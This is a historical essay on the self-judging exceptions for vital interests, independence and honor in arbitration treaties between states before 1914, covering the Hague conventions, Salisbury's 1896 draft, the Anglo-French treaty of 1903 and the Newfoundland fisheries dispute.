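# Vital interests, independence and national honor exceptions in arbitration treaties before 1914

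## Arbitration between states before 1914

In arbitration between states, judges chosen by the parties settle a dispute with a binding award. Between the first Hague Peace Conference in 1899 and the outbreak of war in 1914, governments signed dozens of treaties in which they promised to arbitrate future disputes. Many of those treaties contained a vital interests clause, which exempted disputes that affected a party's vital interests, independence or honor. Britain and France agreed on that wording in October 1903, and other governments copied it. The common understanding at the time was that each party decided for itself whether the clause applied to a dispute. Diplomats and lawyers disagreed about how much of the obligation to arbitrate remained.

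### Arbitrators, mediators and courts

Delegates from twenty-six states wrote the usual definition of arbitration into Article 15 of the convention they adopted at The Hague in July 1899. Under that article, the states in dispute choose their own judges, who settle the matter "on the basis of respect for law" (English text in the Centre for International Law's *1899 Convention for Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, 2019). Under Article 18, states that agree to arbitrate also commit to submit loyally to the award. Some delegates thought this too obvious to need an article. *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* (Hull, 1908), a history drawn from the official minutes, reports that the article's defenders replied that it distinguished arbitration from conciliation, because a state could no more repudiate an award than break a contract.

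A mediator's proposals are only advice and never bind the parties. Under the same convention, the mediator's task is to reconcile the opposing claims and calm resentment, and it ends as soon as either party rejects the proposal. A government could accept mediation and go on mobilizing its army, unless the parties had agreed otherwise.

The delegates also recommended commissions of inquiry to establish the facts of an incident. The parties would be free to decide what to do with a commission's report, but the delegates still limited the recommendation to disputes "involving neither honour nor vital interests".

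Unlike an arbitral tribunal, a standing court has judges who hold office before the dispute begins, so the parties do not pick them for the case. Where both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction, one can bring the other before it. No such court was open to all states before 1914.

No one could enforce an arbitral award either. At the second Hague conference, in 1907, the German delegate Kriege proposed that tribunals should set a deadline for carrying out their awards. British delegates objected and the conference dropped the idea. According to Hull, the reason was that execution depended solely on the parties' good faith, so it was better to avoid any appearance of coercion.

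### Consent before and after a dispute

No state has to arbitrate unless it has agreed to. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1923), which the League of Nations set up after the First World War, called this rule well established when it declined to give an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia. The judges said that a state can consent once and for all, by freely undertaking an obligation, or for a single case without any earlier obligation.

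For most of the nineteenth century, governments agreed to arbitration case by case. Veeder (2020), in *Inter-State Arbitration*, notes that writers usually trace modern arbitration between states to the Jay Treaty between the United States and Britain, which took effect in 1796. Its commissions issued more than 500 decisions in five years on claims left over from the American Revolution. But the commissioners represented the two governments, and Veeder doubts that their work would count as arbitration today.

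The *Alabama* case is a better precedent. The United States accused Britain of breaching its duties as a neutral during the American Civil War, and in 1871 the two governments agreed on a tribunal of five, three of them impartial. Veeder credits the award of 1872 with removing a real risk of war, and says the dispute involved the honor of both sides. So arbitrators could settle a question of honor between great powers. But the two governments had agreed to arbitrate a dispute that already existed, and had not promised in advance to arbitrate questions of honor that might arise later.

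Obligatory (or compulsory) arbitration is a duty, accepted before any dispute arises, to submit a class of disputes to arbitration. States usually accept it in a general arbitration treaty, a standing agreement to arbitrate future disputes. The Russian delegation brought a draft on the subject to The Hague in 1899. In a note that Hull summarizes, the delegation explained that voluntary arbitration suits every kind of dispute, since the parties look at the case before they agree. Obligatory arbitration, it said, cannot cover everything, because no government would bind itself in advance where its honor or its highest interests might be at stake.

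Agreeing to arbitrate before a dispute arises differs from agreeing afterwards largely because the government does not yet know what it could lose. An exception protects it if it misjudges the risk.

### What the 1899 conference created

Russia's attempt to make arbitration obligatory for even a short list of subjects failed, mainly because Germany refused to accept it. The German delegate, Zorn, argued that governments had too little experience of arbitration to commit themselves.

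The delegates adopted statements approving of arbitration instead of a duty to arbitrate. In Article 16 they recognized arbitration as the most effective and equitable means of settling legal questions, especially those about the meaning of treaties, once diplomacy had failed. Romania accepted even this only with a reservation. Hull explains that the other states agreed readily because each would keep the right to decide whether a given case was a legal one. The practice of letting each government classify its own disputes was therefore in place four years before the Anglo-French treaty.

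Article 17 records that states may agree to arbitrate existing or future disputes, and that an agreement may cover all disputes or only some. Baron de Bildt, of Sweden and Norway, asked why the conference should write down a law that everybody already had. Other delegates answered that they wanted to endorse the arbitration treaties already in force and encourage governments to make more.

Article 19 has the same character. In it the signatories reserved a right that sovereign states already had, to conclude new agreements, general or private, extending obligatory arbitration to whatever disputes they might "consider it possible to submit to it". In practice, this left further progress to the governments that wanted it, which usually acted in pairs and decided for themselves how far to go. The 1907 conference renewed the article with small changes. Veeder quotes a German delegate's comment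 on that part of the text: "It is difficult to say less in more words."

The conference created one institution, the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which Britain had proposed. Germany resisted this too, but gave way after Zorn and the American delegate Holls travelled to Berlin to argue for it. The name was a compromise and is misleading. Veeder describes the institution as neither a court nor an arbitration tribunal, still less a permanent one. Each signatory names up to four people of known competence in international law to a list for six-year terms. The International Bureau, an office at The Hague, keeps the list, the archives and the correspondence.

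When two states want to arbitrate, they form a tribunal from the list. If they cannot agree on its members, each appoints two arbitrators and the four choose an umpire. If the four are evenly split, the parties ask a third government to choose the umpire. If they cannot agree on that government, each names a different one and those two choose together.

The parties had to start any arbitration at The Hague themselves. No judges sat there permanently, and a government with a grievance could not summon its opponent. Asser, the Dutch jurist who had helped to draft the 1899 Hague convention, told the 1907 conference that it had produced "a secretariat and a list". Choate, the chief American delegate, pointed out in the same debate that states had brought only four cases in eight years and that about two thirds of the sixty or so judges had never sat. By 1914, on Veeder's count, there had been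 eight arbitrations and two commissions of inquiry under the two Hague conventions.

In Article 27 the signatories also declared it their duty, if a serious dispute threatened to break out between others, to remind them that the Permanent Court was open, and they agreed that nobody could treat the reminder as unfriendly. According to Hull, the French delegates who proposed the article argued that a point of honor often keeps each side from suggesting arbitration first, because the public takes the suggestion for weakness. Holls supported the article but added that the obligation was moral, not legal. In 1907 the delegates went a little further and let a party to the dispute send the Bureau a note offering to arbitrate, which the Bureau had to pass on at once. The other government could still decline, but the offer was now on record.

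### The special agreement

Since there was no sitting court, the parties to each arbitration had to set up their own through a special agreement, or *compromis* in French, signed after the dispute had arisen. Article 31 of the 1899 Convention required this agreement to define the subject of the dispute and the extent of the arbitrators' powers. Article 52 of the Centre for International Law's *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1907) also requires the parties to settle the time for appointing arbitrators, the form and timing of the written pleadings, and the deposit each side must pay toward expenses. Where necessary, they also specify the place of meeting, the languages and any special powers of the tribunal.

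A general arbitration treaty that requires a special agreement for every dispute gives each side a second chance to refuse. If two states with such a treaty quarrel over fishing rights and one asks for arbitration, the other may answer that the quarrel touches its vital interests, and the matter stops there. Even if it admits that the treaty applies, the two governments must still agree on the arbitrators' powers, the dates and the question to be decided, whose wording can largely decide the case. These are sensible things to settle, but a reluctant government can object to one draft after another without ever denying its duty to arbitrate, and an outsider would find it hard to say which draft it should have signed.

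In a country whose legislature had to approve each special agreement, the legislature could block an arbitration that the government had accepted. Count Tornielli, the Italian delegate in 1907, objected to an American proposal on debts that at first made no provision for this. Hull took him to be thinking of the United States Senate.

The German delegation proposed a remedy at the same conference, and the delegates adopted it as Article 53. If diplomacy had failed to produce a special agreement, one party alone could ask the Permanent Court to draw it up. A commission of five would write the agreement and then sit as the tribunal. The article applied to general arbitration treaties concluded or renewed after the new convention came into force, unless they expressly or implicitly excluded it.

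But the delegates added a condition that one party could not go to the Court if the other declared that "in its opinion" the dispute was not subject to compulsory arbitration, unless their treaty let the arbitrators decide that preliminary point. The conference had found a way around obstruction over the special agreement, but a state could still refuse at the earlier stage by denying that the dispute had to be arbitrated. Article 53 is itself a self-judging clause, meaning that the state relying on it decides, wholly or mainly, whether it applies.

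### War as the alternative

Before 1914, a government that refused arbitration was not under a general ban on the use of force, as it would be today. The English jurist W. E. Hall wrote that international law had to accept war "independently of the justice of its origin" and could only regulate its effects. According to *International Law and Resort to Armed Force* (online 2009), this view became more or less general among international lawyers during the nineteenth century. Consistent with it, the signatories of the Hague conventions promised their best efforts to settle disputes peacefully and agreed to try mediation before an appeal to arms "as far as circumstances allow". Odier, the Swiss delegate in 1899, observed that the decision to go to war had so far belonged to the nations in dispute.

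Some historians now dispute that states had a free right to go to war. Hendrik Simon's *The myth of liberum ius ad bellum* compares legal doctrine with what governments did and concludes that this right (*liberum ius ad bellum*) is a myth of legal history. *A century of anarchy?* (Lebow 2025), a review of Simon's later book, summarizes the argument that states felt compelled to justify their wars and that the doctrine of a free right became coherent only late in the nineteenth century. Völkerrechtsblog's *Actions speak louder than words* rejects the thesis under the heading "The Myth of The Myth".

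This disagreement has limited bearing on the arbitration treaties. Even by Simon's dating, the doctrine had taken shape by the time governments were signing them, and a habit of offering justifications for war did not amount to a rule forbidding it. States could therefore lawfully resort to force over a dispute that one party had excluded from arbitration.

The 1907 conference limited this freedom in one case. On the proposal of General Porter, an American delegate, governments agreed not to use force to collect contract debts owed to their nationals. They could still use force if the debtor state refused arbitration, prevented the special agreement from being concluded, or ignored the award. Thirty-nine delegations voted for the plan and five abstained. Refusing to arbitrate these debts therefore had a stated legal consequence, which the vital interests clause did not attach to refusal.

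Some delegates disliked seeing force mentioned in such a text. Ruy Barbosa of Brazil replied that every promise to arbitrate implied the same threat, since force was the only remedy once a state evaded its promise. In Hull's translation, he called leaving the threat unstated "more clever" and stating it "more frank".

### What a self-judged promise could amount to

An exception for vital interests does not by itself make a promise to arbitrate meaningless. If arbitrators decided whether the exception applied, a government could invoke it, lose on that point and still have to arbitrate the dispute. The difficulty arises when two states agree to arbitrate their legal disputes, with a broad exception for those that affect their vital interests, independence or honor, and each may decide alone whether a dispute falls within it. It is then unclear whether either state has promised anything.

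An arbitration treaty that exempts vital interests, independence and national honor may be only a statement of present goodwill. On this view, a government that refuses to arbitrate breaks no duty, because the text allows it to refuse, and it will arbitrate the same disputes it would have arbitrated without the treaty. Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, the German delegate in 1907, had a related worry that a vague worldwide treaty would expose its signatories to the reproach of "offering a formula instead of a fact".

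Another possibility is that the parties have promised to consider each dispute in good faith. Each government then decides for itself whether a dispute affects its vital interests, but it must consider the question and may not claim that they are affected when it believes otherwise. This is a legal duty that a state could breach. Before 1914, a breach was hard to prove because the evidence was in the refusing government's own files, and no court had jurisdiction to look for it. Judges later began to examine whether states had used such clauses honestly, a practice known as good-faith review.

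The remaining possibility is that the promise binds governments politically, even if the legal duty is slight. To refuse arbitration, a government that has signed the treaty must tell its partner, and probably its parliament and newspapers, that a quarrel over a boundary marker or a customs charge touches the nation's honor. A treaty also eases the difficulty the French delegates saw in 1899, since a government that proposes arbitration under a standing agreement is following routine and need not look weak. Sir Edward Fry, the British delegate, made a similar argument for a general treaty in 1907. He conceded that the legal bond would be feeble and indefinite but maintained that nations "are not governed solely by juristic conceptions".

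A government might honor such a treaty out of good faith, to avoid the political damage of refusing, or both, and its motives could change from one dispute to the next. It is hard to tell from the number of arbitrations whether either motive made the treaty more than an empty promise, because the governments most willing to sign such treaties were probably the most willing to arbitrate anyway. Better evidence would be a government that wanted to refuse and could have invoked the clause, but went to arbitration anyway. Political pressure works only if the damage from refusing outweighs what the government fears to lose before the arbitrators, which is least likely in disputes that might lead to war.

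## The drafts of 1896 and 1899 that supplied the wording

Two drafts that were never adopted already contained most of the wording of the vital interests clause. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, sent the first to Washington in March 1896 as the outline of an arbitration treaty with the United States. It let each government decide for itself whether a dispute affected its honor or territory. The Russian delegation brought the second to The Hague in 1899, with an exception for "vital interests" and national honor. Neither draft mentioned independence, which Britain and France added in 1903.

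### Salisbury's heads of a treaty

Salisbury's government was wary of arbitration on large questions. In February 1896, as The Spectator reported, his colleague Arthur Balfour said that arbitration could not always be applied to an issue "going to the very roots of our national life". A few weeks later Salisbury and his attorney general, Richard Webster, drew up seven heads of a treaty. The British jurist Sir Thomas Barclay prints them in full in *New Methods of Adjusting International Disputes and the Future* (1917), and calls the document a historic turning point because it went so far beyond the official attitude elsewhere in Europe.

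Each country would appoint at least two permanent judicial officers. When a dispute arose, each would name one of its officers as arbitrator, and the two arbitrators would first choose an umpire to decide anything they could not agree on.

Article 3 made the award final for money claims of up to £100,000 and for disputes about diplomatic privileges, fishing, navigation and trade. Under Article 4, which covered larger claims and questions of territory, sovereignty or jurisdiction, either government could protest within three months that the award was wrong on the facts or the law. Three senior British judges and three justices of the United States Supreme Court would then review the award, and it would stand only if at least five of the six upheld it.

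Under Article 5, a difference that "in the judgment of either Power" materially affected its honor or the integrity of its territory would go to arbitration only by special agreement, and no one would review that judgment.

Articles 4 and 5 overlapped. A boundary claim was a question of territory under Article 4, but either government could bring it under Article 5 by declaring that it affected the state's territorial integrity. The judges' review would therefore have applied only to territorial disputes that both governments chose to leave under Article 4.

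### The single foreign umpire

Salisbury explained his reasons in a covering letter, which Barclay quotes at length. Salisbury divided disputes between states into two classes. In the first, a government takes up the claim of one of its subjects, usually for money. He did not object to arbitrating these claims, because he thought the process was just like private arbitration and capable, impartial arbitrators were easy to find.

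In the second class, the state claims something for itself, such as territory or sovereign rights. If the matter is important, defeat damages the loser's credit or power, and other nations take sides according to their sympathies. Each great power could name countries whose nationals it would have to reject as judges. Salisbury thought that in a dispute between two great powers, the challenges from both sides would "pretty well exhaust the catalogue" of nations able to supply an arbitrator.

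The two national arbitrators would probably disagree, leaving the decision to the umpire, "one man, and that man a foreigner". There would be no jury to find the facts and no court of appeal to correct errors of law, and the losing side would suspect bias even if there was none. Salisbury did not think nations could take that risk where their standing was at stake or some of their people might come under foreign rule.

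Venezuela claimed about two thirds of British Guiana, and the United States was pressing Britain to arbitrate. *Mr. Olney to Sir Julian Pauncefote*, a note of July 1896 from the American secretary of state to the British ambassador, quotes Salisbury's objection that the claim raised interests unsuited to "an unrestricted arbitration" and attacked titles that nobody had questioned for generations. Olney took the point about old titles seriously and asked whether Britain would submit the whole territory if the arbitrators had to treat sixty years of exclusive occupation as ownership. The two governments settled on fifty years, and the boundary went to arbitration. Setting a rule for the arbitrators was a third way to protect a vital interest, besides excluding the dispute and reviewing the award, but the parties could use it only because they already knew what the dispute was about.

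Salisbury argued in his letter that nobody could be trusted to decide questions of territory or sovereignty alone, not that the law had no answer to them. Review by national judges met that objection fairly well, and he hoped that experience would let the two countries drop the precaution later. The objection supports Article 5 less well, since that article would have let a government refuse even a tribunal it trusted. The Spectator's *Arbitration with America* (July 1896) defended that power on a different ground, that a government had to be able to call a matter too vital for any court, "however able and disinterested".

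### The joint tribunal of 1897

Hansard records that Salisbury laid the correspondence before the House of Lords in July 1896, while the negotiation was still incomplete. According to the encyclopedia entry *Olney-Pauncefote Treaty*, he wanted limited terms, while Olney wanted arbitration to cover as much as possible and the awards to be securely binding. They also disagreed about who should decide whether a dispute touched honor or territory. Salisbury wanted to leave the decision to the executive, while Olney wanted to leave it to the legislature, which would have had to make the claim in public.

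The treaty that Olney and Pauncefote signed on January 11, 1897, omitted the exception. It bound the two countries for five years to arbitrate all differences that diplomacy had failed to settle. Three arbitrators would hear money claims of up to £100,000, and five would hear larger ones. Territorial claims, and questions of principle "of grave general importance affecting the national rights" of either state, would go to a tribunal of three British and three American judges, with no umpire.

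An award was final if at least five of the six judges agreed to it. If the majority was smaller, either government could cancel the award by protesting within three months. If an award was cancelled or the judges divided equally, neither country could resort to hostile measures until one or both had asked a friendly power to mediate.

The requirement of five votes out of six gave each side strong protection. Britain could not finally lose a case it wished to contest unless at least two of the three British judges agreed, and the same held for the Americans. Barclay thought "arbitration" was the wrong word for this. He regarded the tribunal as a joint commission, designed to give governments another stage of negotiation when public feeling had deadlocked them.

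The treaty did not guarantee a settlement, but it demanded more of a reluctant government than Article 5 did. Article 5 let a foreign minister end the matter with one sentence, whereas the signed treaty required the government to argue its case. It could then escape an adverse award only if some of the judges, in practice probably its own, rejected the other side's argument. President Cleveland recommended the treaty to the Senate as a practical plan, but admitted in his *Special Message* (January 1897) that it might disappoint advocates of "immediate, unlimited, and irrevocable arbitration". The Senate rejected the treaty, and the joint tribunal never sat.

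### Russia's draft at The Hague

In January 1899, the Russian foreign minister issued a circular setting out a program for the peace conference, which listed only "voluntary arbitration", alongside good offices and mediation (reprinted in Scott, 1915, *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907*). The draft that the Russian delegation presented at The Hague that spring included some obligation to arbitrate.

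In the explanatory note that Hull summarizes, the Russian delegation gave a quite different reason from Salisbury's for excluding important disputes. It argued that political treaties record a temporary balance of forces between states. When states quarrel over such a treaty, one of them usually wants to change it or be rid of it, not to settle what it means. Arbitrators would have to treat the treaty as binding law, so they could not give that state what it wanted. Better judges would not solve this problem, and the Russians proposed nothing like Salisbury's review.

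The delegation saw more use for compulsory arbitration in small disputes. It conceded that these seldom caused wars, but argued that they soured relations until a chance incident could start one. If arbitration was automatic, governments would not have to take responsibility for the outcome.

Three articles carried out the plan. In the first, the powers undertook to arbitrate certain classes of questions, provided that a dispute touched "neither the vital interests nor the national honor" of either side. Under the second, each state remained the "sole judge" of whether a given case should go to arbitration, except for the cases listed in the article that followed. That third article, number 10 in the Russian draft, made arbitration obligatory for claims to compensation for illegal or negligent acts, and for disputes over the meaning or application of treaties on these subjects:

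- postal and telegraph services, railways and submarine cables;
- the prevention of collisions at sea, and navigation on international rivers and canals between oceans;
- copyright, patents and trademarks;
- money, weights and measures;
- public health, animal disease and phylloxera, an insect that was destroying vineyards;
- inheritance, extradition and cooperation between courts;
- boundaries, on technical points only.

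### Whether the exception reached the list

Barclay says that the list of subjects for obligatory arbitration in Article 10 was itself subject to the exception. Hull reports the exception as part of the first article but does not repeat it when he describes the list as cases that the powers "agree to submit to obligatory arbitration". A reader of Hull could therefore conclude that the listed subjects had to go to arbitration whatever was at stake.

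The wording of the article supports Barclay. Frederick Holls, the American member of the committee that debated it, gives the text in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900). The article's opening sentence makes arbitration obligatory in the listed cases only where they do not affect "vital interests or the national honor". Holls also refers to that phrase when he explains why the committee could accept losing the article, so the delegates evidently read the phrase as part of the obligation. Hull's version of the first article also supports Barclay, since it applies the exception to the classes "mentioned below".

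In Hull's account of the second article, the exception for vital interests and honor applied to the listed disputes, but the "sole judge" rule did not. A government therefore had to arbitrate a listed dispute unless the dispute actually affected its vital interests or honor, and it could not cite any article that made its own opinion on that question conclusive. It had no duty to arbitrate other disputes, because it could decline for any reason.

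Neither Hull nor Holls reports a provision giving that decision to anyone else. In practice a determined government would probably have decided for itself, but the other party could have argued that it was wrong and in breach. Salisbury's Article 5 would have ruled out that argument. The Russian draft therefore contained a real duty to arbitrate, over subjects such as telegraph rates and vine disease, where a plea of national honor would have been hard to make credibly.

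The Russians did not define either term. Barclay later tried to, and listed as vital interests a state's independence and territory, its choice of government and laws, and its right to shelter political refugees. He found national honor much harder to define, since clumsy diplomacy could turn any question into one of honor. The British jurist and politician James Bryce, whom Barclay quotes, doubted in 1904 that honor should be an exception. Bryce thought a third party was most useful on questions of honor, where nations find it hardest to back down, because it let both sides give way without losing dignity.

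### Why the committee dropped the list

Holls moved at once to strike out rivers, canals and money. He told the committee that no American government could let a mostly European court rule on the St. Lawrence or on a future canal through Central America. Money was a party question at home, and one party would take offense at seeing it classed with weights and measures. The committee agreed to the change. The article already contained an exception for vital interests, but the Americans evidently did not think it protected them well enough.

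The delegates also added treaties on aid to the sick and poor. The Dutch jurist Asser proposed including treaties on the wounded in war, but the delegates refused after Zorn, the German delegate, objected that this would bring military operations under arbitration. They then approved the shortened list unanimously on first reading, subject to instructions from their governments.

When the committee returned to the article on July 4, Zorn moved to delete all of it. Martens, the Russian delegate, offered to remove the word "obligatory" and substitute four classes of cases that Germany had already accepted in its own treaties, but Zorn refused. Some members wanted to send the article forward on a majority vote, but the British, American, Italian and Austrian delegates insisted on unanimity, and the committee withdrew all three articles.

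Holls says the delegates understood that giving up a duty to arbitrate was one of the concessions that secured Germany's consent to the Permanent Court of Arbitration. He thought the exchange worthwhile, because such a duty, especially one limited by vital interests and honor, seemed to him "of no importance whatever" beside a court that every great power supported. Holls had helped negotiate the deal in Berlin and had reason to defend it. But his comment also shows how little of the duty an American delegate thought the exception left, even in a draft that did not make each state sole judge of the listed cases.

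### The exception for commissions of inquiry

The phrase survived only in Article 9 of the 1899 Convention, where it limited commissions of inquiry. Martens described these commissions as a safety valve. If officials arrested someone on the wrong side of a frontier and the newspapers demanded action, a government could gain time by sending a commission to find out what had happened.

The article only recommended inquiries, and a government that agreed to one could still withhold information. Even so, Romania, Serbia and Greece wanted to delete the whole title on inquiries, and Holls reports that other powers were ready to support the demand for the exception. He defended the exception on behalf of weak states, which might have good reasons to keep foreign investigators out even when they had nothing to hide. He wrote that a government must judge for itself when to refuse. He admitted that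 the delegates had deliberately made the phrase broad and knew that it could protect "a great amount of guilty concealment".

The English journalist W. T. Stead, whom Holls quotes, expected the plea to discredit any government that used it. He thought a government that said an inquiry into the facts would endanger its essential interests was admitting that those interests depended on hiding the truth. His argument applies better to inquiries than to arbitration, where a state may lose territory or rights even if all the facts are known.

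Barclay traces the exception in the later treaties to Article 10 of the Russian draft, which the committee had discarded. The British and French negotiators of 1903 could equally have taken "honor" and "vital interests" from Article 9 of a convention both their governments had signed.

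## The Anglo-French treaty of 1903 and its copies

Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, and Paul Cambon, the French ambassador, signed their arbitration agreement in London on October 14, 1903. Its three articles appear in English and French in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement between the United Kingdom and France* (1903). The preamble cites Article 19 of the 1899 Hague convention as the agreement's basis. Britain and France had to arbitrate a dispute only if it met all of several conditions.

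### The conditions in the three articles

Article 1 covers differences "of a legal nature, or relating to the interpretation of Treaties existing between" the two countries. The negotiators did not define a legal difference, and it is unclear whether "existing" treaties include any signed after 1903.

Baron de Favereau, the Belgian foreign minister, asked how wording of this kind would apply to the many disputes that mix law and politics. He asked whether one minor legal point would send a dispute to arbitration, however grave the interests at stake, or whether a trace of political interest would keep a mainly legal dispute away from the arbitrators. The Belgian deputy de Béthune quoted these questions in June 1905, in *Projet de loi approuvant les traités d'arbitrage obligatoire conclus par la Belgique*, to explain why Belgium had chosen a different formula.

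The treaty also requires that diplomacy has failed to settle the dispute. It sets no time limit or test for this, so a government that wanted to avoid arbitration could keep negotiating.

The English text excludes from arbitration disputes that "affect" the vital interests, independence or honor of the two states. The French text has *mettent en cause*, which is closer to "call into question" and arguably narrower. A quarrel over customs forms, for example, might slightly affect an important interest without calling it into question. The treaty has no rule about which language prevails.

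The treaty also excluded disputes that concerned the interests of third parties. *Recent Arbitration Treaties Concluded by the United States*, a 1908 editorial in the American Journal of International Law, suggested that this condition was unnecessary because it is elementary that an agreement cannot bind a state that has not joined it. But the condition let Britain or France refuse arbitration because another country had something at stake, even if the award would not bind that country.

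Under Article 2, the two governments must conclude a special agreement in each case before they go to the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The agreement must define the matter in dispute, the arbitrators' powers and the timetable.

Article 3 limits the treaty to five years from signature, with no automatic renewal. The Spectator thought the limit wise, since nobody yet knew how arbitration by a permanent tribunal would work. Belgium sought ten-year terms in its own treaties, which would then continue until one party gave a year's notice.

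### Who decided whether an exception applied

Lansdowne and Cambon did not specify in the 1903 treaty who would decide whether a dispute affected a vital interest, although Salisbury had specified who would decide on the exceptions in his 1896 draft. They worded the exceptions in Article 1 as matters of fact, so a lawyer could have argued that a government broke the treaty if it refused to arbitrate a dispute that did not affect its vital interests, even if it sincerely believed that the dispute did.

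Article 2 of the Belgian-Swiss treaty of November 1904, which de Béthune prints, expressly lets each party judge whether a dispute involves its honor, independence or sovereignty. The article can support either reading of the Anglo-French treaty, because Belgium and Switzerland may have spelled out what everyone already assumed, or they may have thought the right needed stating.

Lawyers read the 1903 treaty as letting each party decide whether a dispute fell within the exceptions. Barclay thought it obvious that either government could set the treaty aside by claiming that a matter was vital or involved national honor. *Reservation Clauses in Agreements for Obligatory Arbitration* (1929), by the American scholar Wilson, likewise described the excluded questions as those that "either party might regard as affecting" its vital interests, independence or honor.

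The main support for this view is Article 2 of the Anglo-French treaty, which required a special agreement for each dispute. If France said a dispute affected its vital interests and Britain disagreed, France could refuse to sign one, and there would be no tribunal to hear the argument. Wilson observes that arbitration under a treaty with this requirement may look obligatory but in reality be voluntary.

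Practice under the 1899 convention, which left each state to decide whether a case could go to arbitration, supported the same conclusion. But the conference's reporter, whom de Béthune quotes, made an exception for obligations under other treaties, and the 1903 agreement was such a treaty. The Hague practice therefore shows what governments were used to, but it does not prove that Britain and France had kept the same freedom toward each other.

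Article 2 gave each government the power to block an arbitration. That does not quite prove that governments had a right to do so, because an unjustified refusal could still have been a breach of the treaty.

Some contemporaries may not have noticed that the treaty created a duty to arbitrate. Article 1 provides that disputes meeting its conditions "shall be referred" to the Permanent Court, but The Spectator, summarizing the treaty three days after the signing, wrote that they "may be referred".

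Barclay saw some merit in a loophole. He thought that the best guarantee of a treaty was the parties' own sense of honor and justice, and that it might be better for a state to escape through a treaty's provisions than to violate it. This is a reasonable defense of the exceptions where a government would have refused arbitration anyway, but it is less persuasive where a government might have gone to arbitration reluctantly if the text had offered no way out.

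### The Newfoundland fisheries as a worked example

A dispute over French fishing rights in Newfoundland, then a self-governing British colony, was an obvious candidate for arbitration under the new treaty. The Spectator expected the treaty to cover half a dozen questions of "rights" there and in West Africa.

The Treaty of Utrecht of 1713 recognized Newfoundland as British but let the French catch and dry fish on part of the coast. In 1783 the two countries changed the limits of that part, and Britain promised to stop its subjects from interrupting the French fishery by their competition and to remove fixed settlements from that shore. Lansdowne's *Despatch to His Majesty's Ambassador at Paris* (1904) summarized the disagreement that followed. France claimed the exclusive right to fish there and regarded every permanent British settlement on the shore as a breach. Britain answered that its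 subjects could fish there too if they did not interrupt the French, and that it had promised to remove only fishing settlements.

Most of this dispute clearly met the first condition. According to Hansard, the British government told the House of Commons in 1889 that the dispute concerned the interpretation of Article 13 of the Treaty of Utrecht and the arrangements of 1783. A related quarrel over bait met the condition less clearly. In 1886 the colony's legislature banned the sale of bait to French vessels on the coasts that the treaties did not cover. It later refused to make concessions on bait unless France ended or reduced its subsidies on fish. Arbitrators interpreting the old treaties could have done little about either the ban or the subsidies.

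It was debatable whether diplomacy had failed. Britain and France had negotiated without success in 1857, 1860, 1874, 1881, 1885 and 1901, but when they signed the arbitration treaty, Lansdowne and Cambon had already been discussing a wider settlement for months. If one government had asked for arbitration that autumn, the other could have truthfully replied that negotiations were still going on.

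Either side could then have invoked the exceptions. Lansdowne wrote that French rights covered about two fifths of the colony's coastline and had obstructed mining and other development. He thought strict enforcement of the French interpretation would have made development there impossible. Britain could have called the development of this coast a vital interest. It could also have argued, less plausibly, that a foreign power's restrictions on settlement in British territory infringed its independence.

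France would have found it harder to plead a vital interest because, as Lansdowne noted, the right to dry fish on the shore had recently been worth little to its fishermen. But he also accepted that France could not be expected, on grounds of "sentiment, as well as of interest", to give up an old national privilege without an equivalent in return. A French minister could have presented that sentiment as a matter of honor.

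Either Britain or France could also have avoided arbitration by saying that the dispute over the French shore concerned the interests of the United States and so failed the treaty's third-party condition. An Anglo-American convention of 1818, which Barclay describes, gave Americans the liberty to fish on certain coasts of Newfoundland. Where those coasts overlapped with the French shore, a ruling that France had an exclusive right would have affected American fishermen.

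If neither government objected, the two still had to write a special agreement, and their last attempt had gone badly. French fishermen who could not get enough bait for cod had set up lobster fisheries on Newfoundland's treaty shore. Britain denied that a right to catch fish included lobsters. In 1891 the two governments agreed to arbitrate the lobster questions alone, but the case never reached the arbitrators. According to Lansdowne, France insisted that Newfoundland first pass the laws needed to carry out the award, and the colony refused.

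The lobster arbitration, which needed the cooperation of a colonial legislature, was also delayed in Paris. In Hansard's *Newfoundland Arbitration*, the British minister Sir James Fergusson explained that both governments had made the agreement subject to their parliaments' approval. Britain's Parliament had approved it, but the French government had only its Senate's approval and had not yet gone to the Chamber of Deputies.

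The Anglo-French treaty gave Newfoundland no formal role, but in practice its ministers could probably have stopped a special agreement. Since 1857 British policy had been not to add to Newfoundland's treaty burdens without consulting the colonial government, and *Responsible government in the Dominions* reports that Britain had twice dropped arrangements with France because the colony objected.

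The treaty's five-year term was the last obstacle, because a government could have prolonged the drafting until October 1908 and then declined to renew. The treaty made no provision for a dispute still pending when it expired.

None of this happened, because Britain and France settled the matter by negotiation on April 8, 1904, as part of a larger bargain over Egypt and Morocco. France gave up its right to land and dry fish on the treaty shore. In return, Britain agreed to compensate the people working in the French fishery. In Africa, it also altered the Gambia frontier to give France access to the navigable part of the river, ceded the Los Islands off French Guinea, and moved a boundary in Nigeria so that French convoys to Lake Chad could avoid a waterless detour.

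Neither government invoked the vital interests clause, so the case cannot show how much the exceptions weakened the treaty. It does show that arbitration could be unattractive even when a dispute was legally well suited to it. Arbitrators could have decided which government had interpreted the treaties correctly, but they could not have offered France African territory in exchange for a right it was entitled to keep. The colony's coast would have remained encumbered if France had won, and France would have received no compensation if it had lost. The two governments might well have preferred to negotiate even under a treaty with no exceptions.

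### What "vital interests", "independence" and "honor" meant

The governments never agreed on definitions of the three terms, and lawyers also struggled to define them. The Institute of International Law, a private association of jurists, tried in 1904. According to Wilson's brief account, members pointed out that "independence" was ambiguous, and the Belgian jurist Descamps suggested replacing "national honor" or "vital interests" with "inalienable rights". That wording would at least have required a government to name a right, though the government could still have argued about which rights were inalienable. The jurists who drafted the plan for the Permanent Court of International Justice after the First World War considered a similar phrase and abandoned it.

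"Independence" can mean a country's existence as a separate state, or its freedom to run its affairs without outside control. Any binding award reduces a state's freedom in the second sense, so under that reading a state could invoke the exception in any dispute. Elihu Root, who negotiated the American treaties of 1908 as secretary of state, preferred the first meaning. He later told the Senate, in a speech that Wilson quotes, that a question involving a nation's independence could not be justiciable (decidable by rules of law), because that would mean "a right of capital punishment". On Root's reading the exception would rarely matter, because few disputes threaten a state's existence and almost no government would agree to arbitrate one that did.

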